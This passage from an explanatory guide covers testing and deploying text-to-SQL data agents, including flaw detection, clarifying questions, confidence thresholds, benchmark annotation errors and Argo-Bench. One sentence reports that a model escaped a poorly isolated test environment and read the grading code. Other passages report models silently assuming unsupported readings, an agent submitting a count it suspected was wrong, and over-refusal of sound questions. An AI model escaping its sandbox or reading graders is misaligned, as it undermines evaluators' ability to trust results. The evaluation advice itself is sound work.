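|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or unclear wording | "Which clients are on an anticoagulant?", the day after Ada stops warfarin | It leaves Ada out without mentioning her |
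| Contradictory conditions | "Which clients take ibuprofen but no anti-inflammatory?" | It reports "none", as if this were a finding about the clients |
| Missing data | "What dose of ibuprofen does Ada take?" | The tables contain no doses, so it gives a typical dose from its training |
| Beyond the store | "Which clients will need more visits next month?" | It lists the clients who had the most visits last month |

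A question can also contain a false assumption about the data. If the manager asks when Cleo stopped taking warfarin, but Cleo never took it, a query for the end date returns no rows. An agent that replies "no end date recorded" wrongly implies that she still takes it.

A semantic layer that defines "on" removes that ambiguity for everyone, but nobody can define every phrase in advance.

### How often models notice the flaw

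To build their benchmark, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.1 introduce one flaw into each of 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD, mostly by rewriting the question. Another model and human reviewers rejected most of the candidates. In one example, a question asks for the "person with id 5" in a film database, and a model silently takes "person" to mean "actor".

Sixteen models answered both the flawed questions and the originals, with three different prompts. One prompt just requested SQL, one added that the question might contain errors, and one asserted that the question was flawed, even when it was an original. These are the results for four of the models and the average of all 16:

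| Model | Flaws noticed, no warning | Flaws noticed, "may contain errors" | Flaws noticed, "is flawed" | Originals given SQL, "may contain errors" | Originals given SQL, "is flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 67% | 85% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% | 72% | 93% | 96% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 71% | 92% | 99.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 72% | 97% | 74% | 0.4% |
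| Average of 16 | 32% | 67% | 93% | 90% | 52% |

When the models were not warned, Claude Opus 5.5 detected the most flaws, but only 49 percent of them. Newer models do better than their predecessors, as Claude Opus 4.6 detected 28 percent and GPT-5.4 detected 26 percent.

When the prompt asserted that a question was flawed, models caught nearly all the flawed questions but also rejected many sound ones, so the high catch rates partly reflect models following the prompt. Suppose 5 of every 100 questions are flawed. At these rates, GPT-6.1 Sol would catch nearly all five but refuse to write SQL for about 62 of the 95 sound ones. With the milder warning, it would catch three or four and refuse about four sound ones, which is a much better trade-off. Some of these refusals may be correct, because benchmark questions are sometimes faulty.

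The milder warning worked much better for some flaws than others. On average, models noticed 97 percent of contradictory conditions and 86 percent of questions that needed outside knowledge, but only 24 percent of ambiguous questions. This is a serious weakness for the nurse's question, which looks ordinary. Lin and colleagues analysed 8,000 failures in which models missed a flaw, and in 73 percent of them the model had added an assumption that nothing in the question or schema supported.

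### Letting the agent ask the user

An agent that can talk to its user can ask what an ambiguous request means instead of guessing. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 900 tasks for *BIRD-INTERACT* by taking clear requests and making them ambiguous. They replaced exact conditions with vague phrases such as "elderly people", or removed definitions from the documentation. A language model playing the user could supply the missing information if the agent asked.

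Agents had a limited budget, which in the conversation mode allowed as many questions as the task had planted ambiguities, plus three. In 2025 results on the 600 harder tasks, GPT-5 completed 8.7 percent in this mode and 17 percent when it could decide for itself when to ask and when to explore the database. These scores don't measure clarification alone, because each task also had a follow-up request. But GPT-5 did significantly better when it received the clarification dialogues of two other models, which suggests that its questions had limited its performance more than its SQL had.

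*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of asking clarifying questions by keeping only the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 could solve when given every clarification in advance. On 171 tasks from the easier set, the model scored 22.8 percent in a single attempt and 74.3 percent when it could explore the database and ask questions.

The model still asked too few questions. The tasks contained 3.6 ambiguities on average, and it asked 2.3 questions. More than half of its correct answers depended on at least one assumption it had not checked with the user. Such answers are right by luck, like the home-care query's answer of 2, which counted past ibuprofen users.

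Instructing the model to ask ten questions raised accuracy to 88.9 percent, but only about half of the questions were about a planted ambiguity. Nearly three of the ten were about unimportant points, and nearly two were ones the user couldn't answer. A real user would probably lose patience sooner than a simulated one.

Planning the questions first helped, but the model often abandoned its plan. On average, it asked 3.3 of the 4.1 questions it had listed. Li and colleagues therefore moved the list into a separate program, PlanPool. The agent can add or drop questions, but it can't submit its SQL until the list is empty. PlanPool raised accuracy to 81.3 percent with 4.2 questions per task. On a larger set of 225 tasks, it covered more of the ambiguities, but accuracy was 67.1 percent, the same as when the model asked freely.

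Giving the model all the database information at the start made it ask fewer questions and lowered its accuracy to 69.6 percent. Semantic layers had a similar effect on strong agents, which sometimes stopped checking the data once they had a description of it.

A clarifying question is useful when its answer changes the result. *ABISS* (2026) classes "What time period does 'recent' refer to?" as relevant to a request for recent courses, but treats a question about sort order as a secondary technical matter. The home-care agent can often test whether the answer matters before asking. It can run one query for clients who are on an anticoagulant today and another that also includes clients whose treatment ended in the past week. If both return the same names, the agent doesn't need to interrupt the nurse.

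### Questions to ask before building the system

Some ambiguities are better settled once, before anyone uses the system. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find out what a customer needs from a text-to-SQL system. They based the test on a four-month project at a large company, where they recorded 17 requirements and six decisions that the customer had left open. A simulated customer began with a vague request, and the agent had to discover the rest, such as how fast the system must be and which data it may use.

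Fifteen models each attempted the task ten times at three levels of vagueness. Together they recovered 60 percent of the withheld requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 82 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 75 percent, and the open-weight models between 42 and 49 percent. A language model scored the results and matched human judgment on only 71 percent of the labels checked, so small differences between models mean little.

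A more detailed opening request didn't reliably help. Claude models drew out 71 percent of the requirements missing from every version of the request when the opening was vaguest, and 54 percent when it was most detailed, possibly because a detailed request seems complete. In the final document, the agents also omitted or misstated 21 percent of the requirements that the customer had disclosed. One run left out the speed limits, although a system that ignored them would fail the customer's test.

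In a separate test, agents then built the system, and only two of the eight main runs met all the customer's targets. A person should therefore compare the list of requirements with the conversation before building starts. The list should also include open decisions. If the head of nursing hasn't decided whether "on" covers a drug that is still having an effect, the agent should record the question as undecided rather than fill in an answer.

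### Answering, asking or declining

Whether to answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. Suppose a right answer has benefit b, a wrong one has cost c, and declining is worth 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected value of giving it is:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p is greater than c / (b + c). If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit from a right one, the agent should answer when p is above 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.8 if the harm is four times the benefit, and to 0.9 if it is nine times. A threshold of 0.5 might be enough for a rough count used to plan next month's staffing, while a list of clients on anticoagulants might need 0.9.

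Asking makes sense if the reply would raise p by enough to justify the interruption. Suppose b is 1, c is 4 and p is 0.6. Answering immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so declining, which is worth 0, is better. If asking the nurse a question would raise p to 0.95 but use up time and patience valued at 0.2, asking is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.55, which makes it the best option. If the time and patience are valued at 0.8 instead, asking is worth −0.05, and the agent should decline. Asking is also pointless when the user can't supply the missing information.

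### Whether confidence can support a threshold

The threshold works only if the agent's estimate of p is calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers it rates at 0.8 are right. A model's stated confidence is usually not calibrated. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its SQL for 800 BIRD questions. The model reported at least 90 percent confidence in 99 percent of the queries, but only 47 percent were right.

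Richardson also compared other signals by how often they rank a right query above a wrong one, where guessing scores 50 percent. Agreement among drafts scored 68 percent at best. A separate model judging the query scored up to 78 percent, and combining judge models from two companies scored 82 percent because they made different mistakes. After calibration on other questions, the combined estimate was off by about 3 percentage points on average.

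However, good calibration doesn't improve the answers. When the target was at most 20 percent wrong answers, filtering by a score that combined all the signals left only 9 percent of the questions answered, and 14 percent of those answers were wrong. Filtering by agreement alone didn't meet the target at any threshold.

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for questions about a hospital database. The team trained small classifiers to estimate p from an agent's queries, results and error messages. The raw estimates were too high. GPT-4o-mini answers rated 0.9 or above were right 71 percent of the time. The team corrected this by replacing each score with the share of past answers with similar scores that were right.

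At a threshold of 0.5, the system cut the share of questions that GPT-4o answered from 84 to 55 percent, and the accuracy of those answers rose from 54 to 69 percent. At 0.8, it did no better than refusing every question, because GPT-4o was so rarely reliable enough. Refusing early also saves work. GPT-4o answered a third of the questions that the database couldn't answer, and took 58 percent more steps on those than on the ones it correctly refused.

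With a stronger model, most answers pass the threshold, and the problem is finding the few that shouldn't. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested GPT-5.1 on Spider, where a grading model accepted 92.6 percent of its answers. Requiring at least four of five samples to agree let through 90 percent of the answers, and 95.5 percent of those were right, but they included 40 of the 73 wrong answers. GPT-5.1's answer was still right 81 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5's result differed, so disagreement between companies' models is a useful warning but a weak reason to withhold an answer.

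Venkat and Anjali also audited the confidence score in their own company's product. On BIRD, answers that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only 62.5 percent of the time. An organisation can avoid trusting such a score too much by checking a few hundred of its own answers. If the home-care service finds that 170 of 200 answers with full agreement were right, it can treat full agreement as p = 0.85, which meets a threshold of 0.8 but not 0.9.

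Agreement between samples does not reveal a misreading that they all share. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative case in which someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. Counting the rows that name the state in the location column gives 2, but the correct answer is 213. The organisation stopped filling in that column years ago, and the state now appears only at the start of each site's identifier. A model sampled five times could make this mistake every time.

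### What to show with the answer

Someone who knows the organisation may recognise a misreading that the model missed, but only if the answer includes the interpretation. Venkat and Anjali recommend showing the queries, the records they read and the definitions they used. For the manager's question, the home-care agent could return this:

```
2 clients are on an anti-inflammatory: Ada (ibuprofen), Ben (naproxen).
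Counted: courses that had started and not ended on 6 December 2026.
Gels and creams count. Medicines clients buy themselves may be missing.
Source: medication and drug tables, read 6 December 2026, 10:15.
Latest change to the medication table: 20 November 2026.
Query: [open]
```

The names are probably the most useful part, because a manager who can't read SQL may still know that Ben stopped naproxen on Friday. Song and colleagues note that clinicians can rarely check the SQL and tend to accept confident output even when it is wrong. The plain-English interpretation should therefore appear next to the number, and the query can be one click away.

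A query that ran this morning can still return old information if nobody has updated the table for two weeks. Software should copy the query, the date it ran and the date the table was last updated from its logs, because a model may describe its query inaccurately. For example, the model might write "current clients" above a query that doesn't filter by end date.

An agent that declines to answer should give a specific reason, such as "The medication table doesn't record doses." For the nurse's question, the agent could cover both readings without asking which was meant: "No client has a current course of an anticoagulant. Ada's warfarin ended yesterday." If it adds that warfarin's effect lasts several days, it should say that this is general knowledge and not from the service's records.

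## Testing the whole system

An agent's accuracy depends on its model, its description of the data, its checks and the questions people ask, so a builder has to test them together. The usual test runs each of the agent's queries alongside a gold query and compares the results. This test takes little effort, but it accepts some wrong queries and rejects some right ones, and many gold queries are faulty.

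### What execution accuracy measures

A test program runs both queries on the same database and calculates:

execution accuracy = questions where the two results match / all questions

Suppose the home-care service tests its agent on the manager's question, "How many clients are on an anti-inflammatory?" The service has three copies of its database: one with data from 6 December, one with data from 15 October, and one with invented data. In the invented copy, Ada takes naproxen as well as ibuprofen, and Cleo takes the steroid prednisolone.

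| Query | 6 December | 15 October | Invented copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold query | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaves out the end date | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaves out `DISTINCT` | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Looks for NSAIDs only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three faulty queries pass on the December data. The October data reveal only the missing end date, and the invented copy reveals only the other two faults. The ibuprofen query that was right by accident in December fails on both other copies.

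The opposite error is rejecting a good query. If the manager asks which clients are on an anti-inflammatory, the gold query may return only names. An agent that returns each name with the drug fails a strict comparison, although the manager would probably prefer its answer. An agent that leaves out clients who use gels also fails if the gold query includes them, even if nobody has told the agent whether the service counts gels.

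### More databases and looser comparisons

Software can search for data on which two queries give different results, so nobody has to create test copies of the database by hand. *SpotIt* (2026) describes a program that uses formal verification to do this for the agent's query and the gold query. When Zhu and Choi ran a similar search during training, it found such data for about a third of the queries that had passed.

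*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the steps the database would take to run the gold query. It lists situations the data should include, such as a blank value or a row without a match in the other table. A solver then finds rows that create those situations. In one example, one query counts school names in a county and the other counts school codes. The results differ only if a school has no name, because `COUNT` skips blanks. If the database never allows a blank name, the two queries are equivalent, so users need to specify which rules their data obey.

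The other remedy is to compare results less strictly. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, provide several comparisons in one program, and each has its own weakness:

| Comparison | What passes | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same rows and columns | Rejects a harmless extra column |
| Set comparison, as in BIRD | The same rows, ignoring order and repeats | Accepts a ranked list in the wrong order |
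| Subset | Results that differ only by missing or extra columns | Accepts an answer without a column the user needs |
| Several gold queries | A match with any of them | Rejects a valid reading that nobody listed |
| Language model as judge | Whatever the model considers correct | Accepts a misreading that the judge shares |

The toolkit can also disregard matches between two empty results. A query with a misspelled drug name returns no rows, and so does a correct query for a drug that nobody takes.

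The best way to compare answers depends on the question, so Zhu and Choi labelled their corrected examples with the type of comparison to use. For example, they accept any two papers from the full list when the question asks for "any two papers", and they require the right order when it asks for a ranked list.

A partial score such as F1 gives some credit for an incomplete list. If the right answer is Ada and Ben, and the agent returns only Ada, its F1 score is 67 out of 100, because everything it returned is correct but it found only half the names. If it returns Ada, Ben and Cleo, the score is 80. This scoring may suit a mailing list, but for a list of clients at risk of bleeding, a missing name is usually much worse than an extra one, so the service should count the two errors separately.

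### Where the main benchmarks stand

Spider 2.0-Snow, the most widely reported version of Spider 2.0, has 547 questions about databases held on the cloud service Snowflake. The best score at its release was 23.8 percent. An earlier copy of the leaderboard, in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, shows a top score of 90.3 percent. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 24 September 2026 the top scores were 96.7 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow and 82.4 percent on BIRD. People score 93.0 percent on BIRD.

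The BIRD leaderboard probably understates what current models can do. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores in the mid-80s for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The same team's trained model matched people on corrected BIRD questions and cost 56 cents per question with 16 drafts.

The two leaderboards also differ in how well they protect their answers. BIRD's organisers keep the test questions hidden, while XLANG Lab, which runs Spider 2.0, has published the correct results for all its questions so that teams can test themselves. A team could therefore adjust its system until its output matched those results, even without intending to cheat. This makes the score of 96.7 percent weaker evidence of how the system would do on a new database.

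### Errors in the gold queries

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmarks' examples for annotation errors in three steps. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 ran trial queries on the databases and wrote a report about each example. SQL experts then checked every example it had flagged. Finally, they looked for the same faults in other examples from the same databases, and for BIRD they added faults from an earlier human audit.

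The audit found errors in 263 of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a public selection of BIRD questions, or 52.8 percent. Spider 2.0-Snow had public gold queries for only 121 of its questions, and 76 of those examples, or 62.8 percent, contained errors. The audit used the August 2025 versions of the Spider queries. XLANG Lab updated them that October, so the current error rate may be lower. The figures include ambiguous questions and wrong hints, which don't always change a score.

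One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The gold query sorts lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:05" because 1 comes before 2. It would therefore treat an eleven-minute lap as faster than a two-minute one, but no lap in the data was slow enough to reveal the fault. It was also unclear whether the question covered one year's race or all of them. Jin and colleagues reworded the question, changed the query to convert the times to numbers, and added an invented eleven-minute lap to the database so that sorting as text would give the wrong answer.

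Other faults came from the grading. In seven of the Spider examples, the gold query removed quotation marks from the text it returned. The questions didn't mention this, so an agent that left the marks in place failed.

To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD development questions, 48 of which needed changes, and ran 16 open-source agents on both versions. On average, 16 answers per agent changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The agent CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. For 12 of the CHESS answers that became right, only the gold query had changed. In five of these, the original annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a count and CHESS had correctly included it.

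A few agents did worse. SFT CodeS-15B, a small trained model, fell from 56 to 52 percent, partly because it had left out `DISTINCT` in the same places as the annotators.

With only 100 questions, each score is uncertain by 8 to 10 points, so the new ranking isn't reliable in detail either. But every agent answered the same questions in both versions, and the two rankings were only weakly related. Someone who picked an agent for its place on the original leaderboard could easily have picked a mediocre one. Jin and colleagues couldn't audit the hidden test questions used for BIRD's main leaderboard, so nobody outside the project knows how many are faulty.

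Benchmark organisers do fix errors. According to the site for BIRD, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023), a cleaner version of the development questions raised GPT-4's score from 46.4 to 49.2 percent in September 2023. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, even if the benchmark keeps the same name.

### Argo-Bench: acting on the data

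Argo-Bench, from October 2026, tests whether an agent can do a data analyst's job in a simulated company. The company delivers restaurant food in New York, and its database has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, covering 81 million orders in 2024. Some facts in the simulation, such as which couriers stole orders, are not in the tables.

In one kind of task, the agent must find and ban fraudulent accounts. A program scores the bans by the fraud losses they prevent, minus the revenue lost by banning honest customers. Other tasks require a forecast, a budget or the data for a dashboard. There are 210 tasks, and a model solves a task if it scores at least 95 out of 100.

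Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 14 models, solving 34.8 percent of the tasks. Its average score was 59.5, and it cost $4.71 per task. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.6 percent at $2.71 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 24.8 percent at $0.49. Opus averaged 90 on finance tasks but 35 on forecasting tasks.

In many failures, the agent carefully analyzed the wrong thing. One task depended on how many location reports the couriers' phones had sent each month. Idle phones report every half hour, but the database keeps only one report an hour. Of 47 completed attempts, 46 got every month wrong. GPT-6 Astra noticed that its count might not match what the phones had sent, but submitted it anyway.

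Another task was to cut $9.6 million from the annual budget for courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra made its cuts where the bonuses bought the fewest hours of work. But the company pays bonuses mainly to avoid expensive surge pay at busy times, and the plan lost $86,281. An equal cut everywhere would have saved about $400,000. Opus worked out what the bonuses were for and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. When the task description explained the purpose of the bonuses and mentioned that the data included an experiment, the average score across models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. Similarly, the most useful entries in a semantic layer are decisions that an agent can't easily find in the data.

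Tomitsuka and colleagues work for TextQL, which sells data agents, so the company benefits if general models seem inadequate for this work. The comparison doesn't include a TextQL product. The team published the tasks and one version of the database, but not the simulator or the grading program, so the scores are harder for others to check. Each model attempted each task only once at each setting.

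### Why 97 percent and 35 percent can both be right

Spider 2.0-Snow and Argo-Bench test different work under different conditions:

| | Spider 2.0-Snow | Argo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent produces | The result of a query | A ban list, forecast, budget, dashboard or reported figure |
| What counts as right | A match with the stored result | A score of at least 95, based on the simulator's facts |
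| Systems tested | Mostly built for this kind of task | General models, all with the same simple agent |
| Correct answers | Public | Private |

Errors also accumulate over longer tasks. If a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole task only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). This figure is close to Opus's result by coincidence, and real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows how an agent can be good at single queries and still fail most long tasks.

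Neither score predicts how an agent would do in a particular company. Argo-Bench's database is easier to work with than many real ones because it has no outdated tables or conflicting figures. The consultants who helped design it named this as the biggest difference from their customers' systems. But its agents also had no semantic layer and no colleague to ask, which made their task harder.

### Collecting questions and gold queries

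A buyer may not have a public benchmark score for an agent. OpenAI launched a data agent on 10 September 2026 without publishing a benchmark result, in the same week that its competitor Databricks released a benchmark (Kerner, 2026, *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*). An organisation can get better evidence from a test on its own data, where an agent also cannot rely on memorised identifiers.

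The home-care service could collect 200 answerable questions from staff messages and keep the original wording, including the vague parts. It should add perhaps 40 that the agent ought to question or decline, since PremiseSQL found that models often answer flawed questions without comment. The service should hide about a quarter of the questions from whoever improves the agent, because otherwise the agent may do well only on the questions used to improve it.

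Two people should each write a gold query for every question independently, then compare the results on all three copies of the database. If the results differ, one of the queries may be wrong, or the question may have two valid readings. If the question has two readings, the head of nursing can choose one, or the test can accept both.

Zhu and Choi's experts used a checklist that suits this step. They checked that the database could answer the question, that the question had one interpretation, and that every condition in it affected the result. They also checked the query's joins, ties, duplicates, missing values and filters, among other things. A second expert then rejected 16 percent of the first expert's corrections, so even careful experts' work needs review.

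A language model can help find faults, but it can't replace the other person. In Zhu and Choi's project, an o3-based reviewer was right about 91 percent of the examples it flagged, but it found only about a quarter of all the faulty ones. A similar reviewer found 86 percent of the faults from the earlier human audit of BIRD Mini-Dev, so the performance of these reviewers varies a lot. Zhu and Choi had each expert examine an example before reading the model's report, which made the expert less likely to simply agree with it.

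### Repeating runs and separating the failures

The same agent may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, so the service should run each question about five times. On a set of 200 questions, an average of 80 percent could mean that the agent answers 160 correctly every time and the other 40 never. In that case, it probably lacks some knowledge, and a better description may help. The same average could also mean that the agent answers every question correctly in four runs out of five, and then taking the most common answer might fix most of the errors.

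Each run should start without memory or notes from earlier runs, so the agent can't reuse an old answer. The gold queries should also be somewhere the agent can't reach. While Tomitsuka and colleagues were developing Argo-Bench, one model got out of a poorly isolated test environment and read the grading code.

A single accuracy figure hides the difference between a wrong answer and no answer. Suppose the service tests two agents on the 200 answerable questions:

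| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 160 | 160 |
| Silent error | 30 | 8 |
| Refusal | 6 | 30 |
| Error message or timeout | 4 | 2 |

Both agents are 80 percent accurate. If a right answer scores 1, a silent error scores −4, and any other outcome scores 0, then Agent A's total is 160 − 30 × 4 = 40 and Agent B's is 160 − 8 × 4 = 128. Agent B is the better choice for questions about medication. The service should report results on the 40 flawed questions separately, because refusing to answer one of them is a success.

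If the agent can change records, the test should compare copies of the database taken before and after each task, rather than rely only on the agent's message that it has updated the record. For example, "Ada stopped ibuprofen today" should change exactly one row.

### How precise the result is

Even a perfect set of gold queries leaves some uncertainty, because 200 questions are only a sample of what staff might ask. If a share p of n questions is right, the usual 95 percent margin is:

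1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an agent answers 80 percent of 200 questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points either way. Its accuracy on all such questions is therefore plausibly between 74.5 and 85.5 percent. With 50 questions the margin is 11 points, which is small enough to identify a very poor agent but too large to choose between two good ones. Halving the 5.5-point margin takes four times as many questions, or 800.

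Running 200 questions five times gives a better estimate of how the agent does on those questions, but the sample is still 200, and they might be unusually easy. Ten rewordings of the manager's question also add much less information than ten different questions. For the same reason, Tomitsuka and colleagues based their margins on 146 underlying scenarios rather than all 210 tasks.

Comparing two agents on the same questions is more precise than comparing two separate scores. Suppose one gets 80 percent and the other 73 percent. If they had answered different sets of 200 questions, the margin on the 7-point difference would be about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose they answered the same questions, and only the better agent was right on 20 of them, while only the other was right on 6. The margin is then:

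1.96 × √(20 + 6 − (20 − 6)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.049

The difference is 7 points with a margin of 4.9, so the better agent probably does have an advantage.

Rare errors need a different calculation. If an agent makes no silent errors on 200 questions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5 percent. That would be about five silent errors a week at fifty questions a day.

### Testing again after a change

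The service should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the descriptions, the checks or the schema. It should keep the fixed copies of the database for these tests, because the right answers change every week with the live data. If the score on these copies falls after the service switches to a new model, the model is the likely cause.

A change in how staff enter data can also make the gold queries wrong. Once staff start recording planned end dates, a gold query that looks for blank end dates is no longer correct, and an agent that correctly compares the end date with today's date will fail the test. The two people who wrote the gold queries therefore have to review them first and add rows with planned end dates to the test copies.

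Staff will also find errors that the test missed. Each error should become a new test question, with its own pair of gold queries, before anyone tries to fix it. The service should score these questions separately, because they come from known failures and would otherwise make the agent appear to get worse every time someone reports a mistake.
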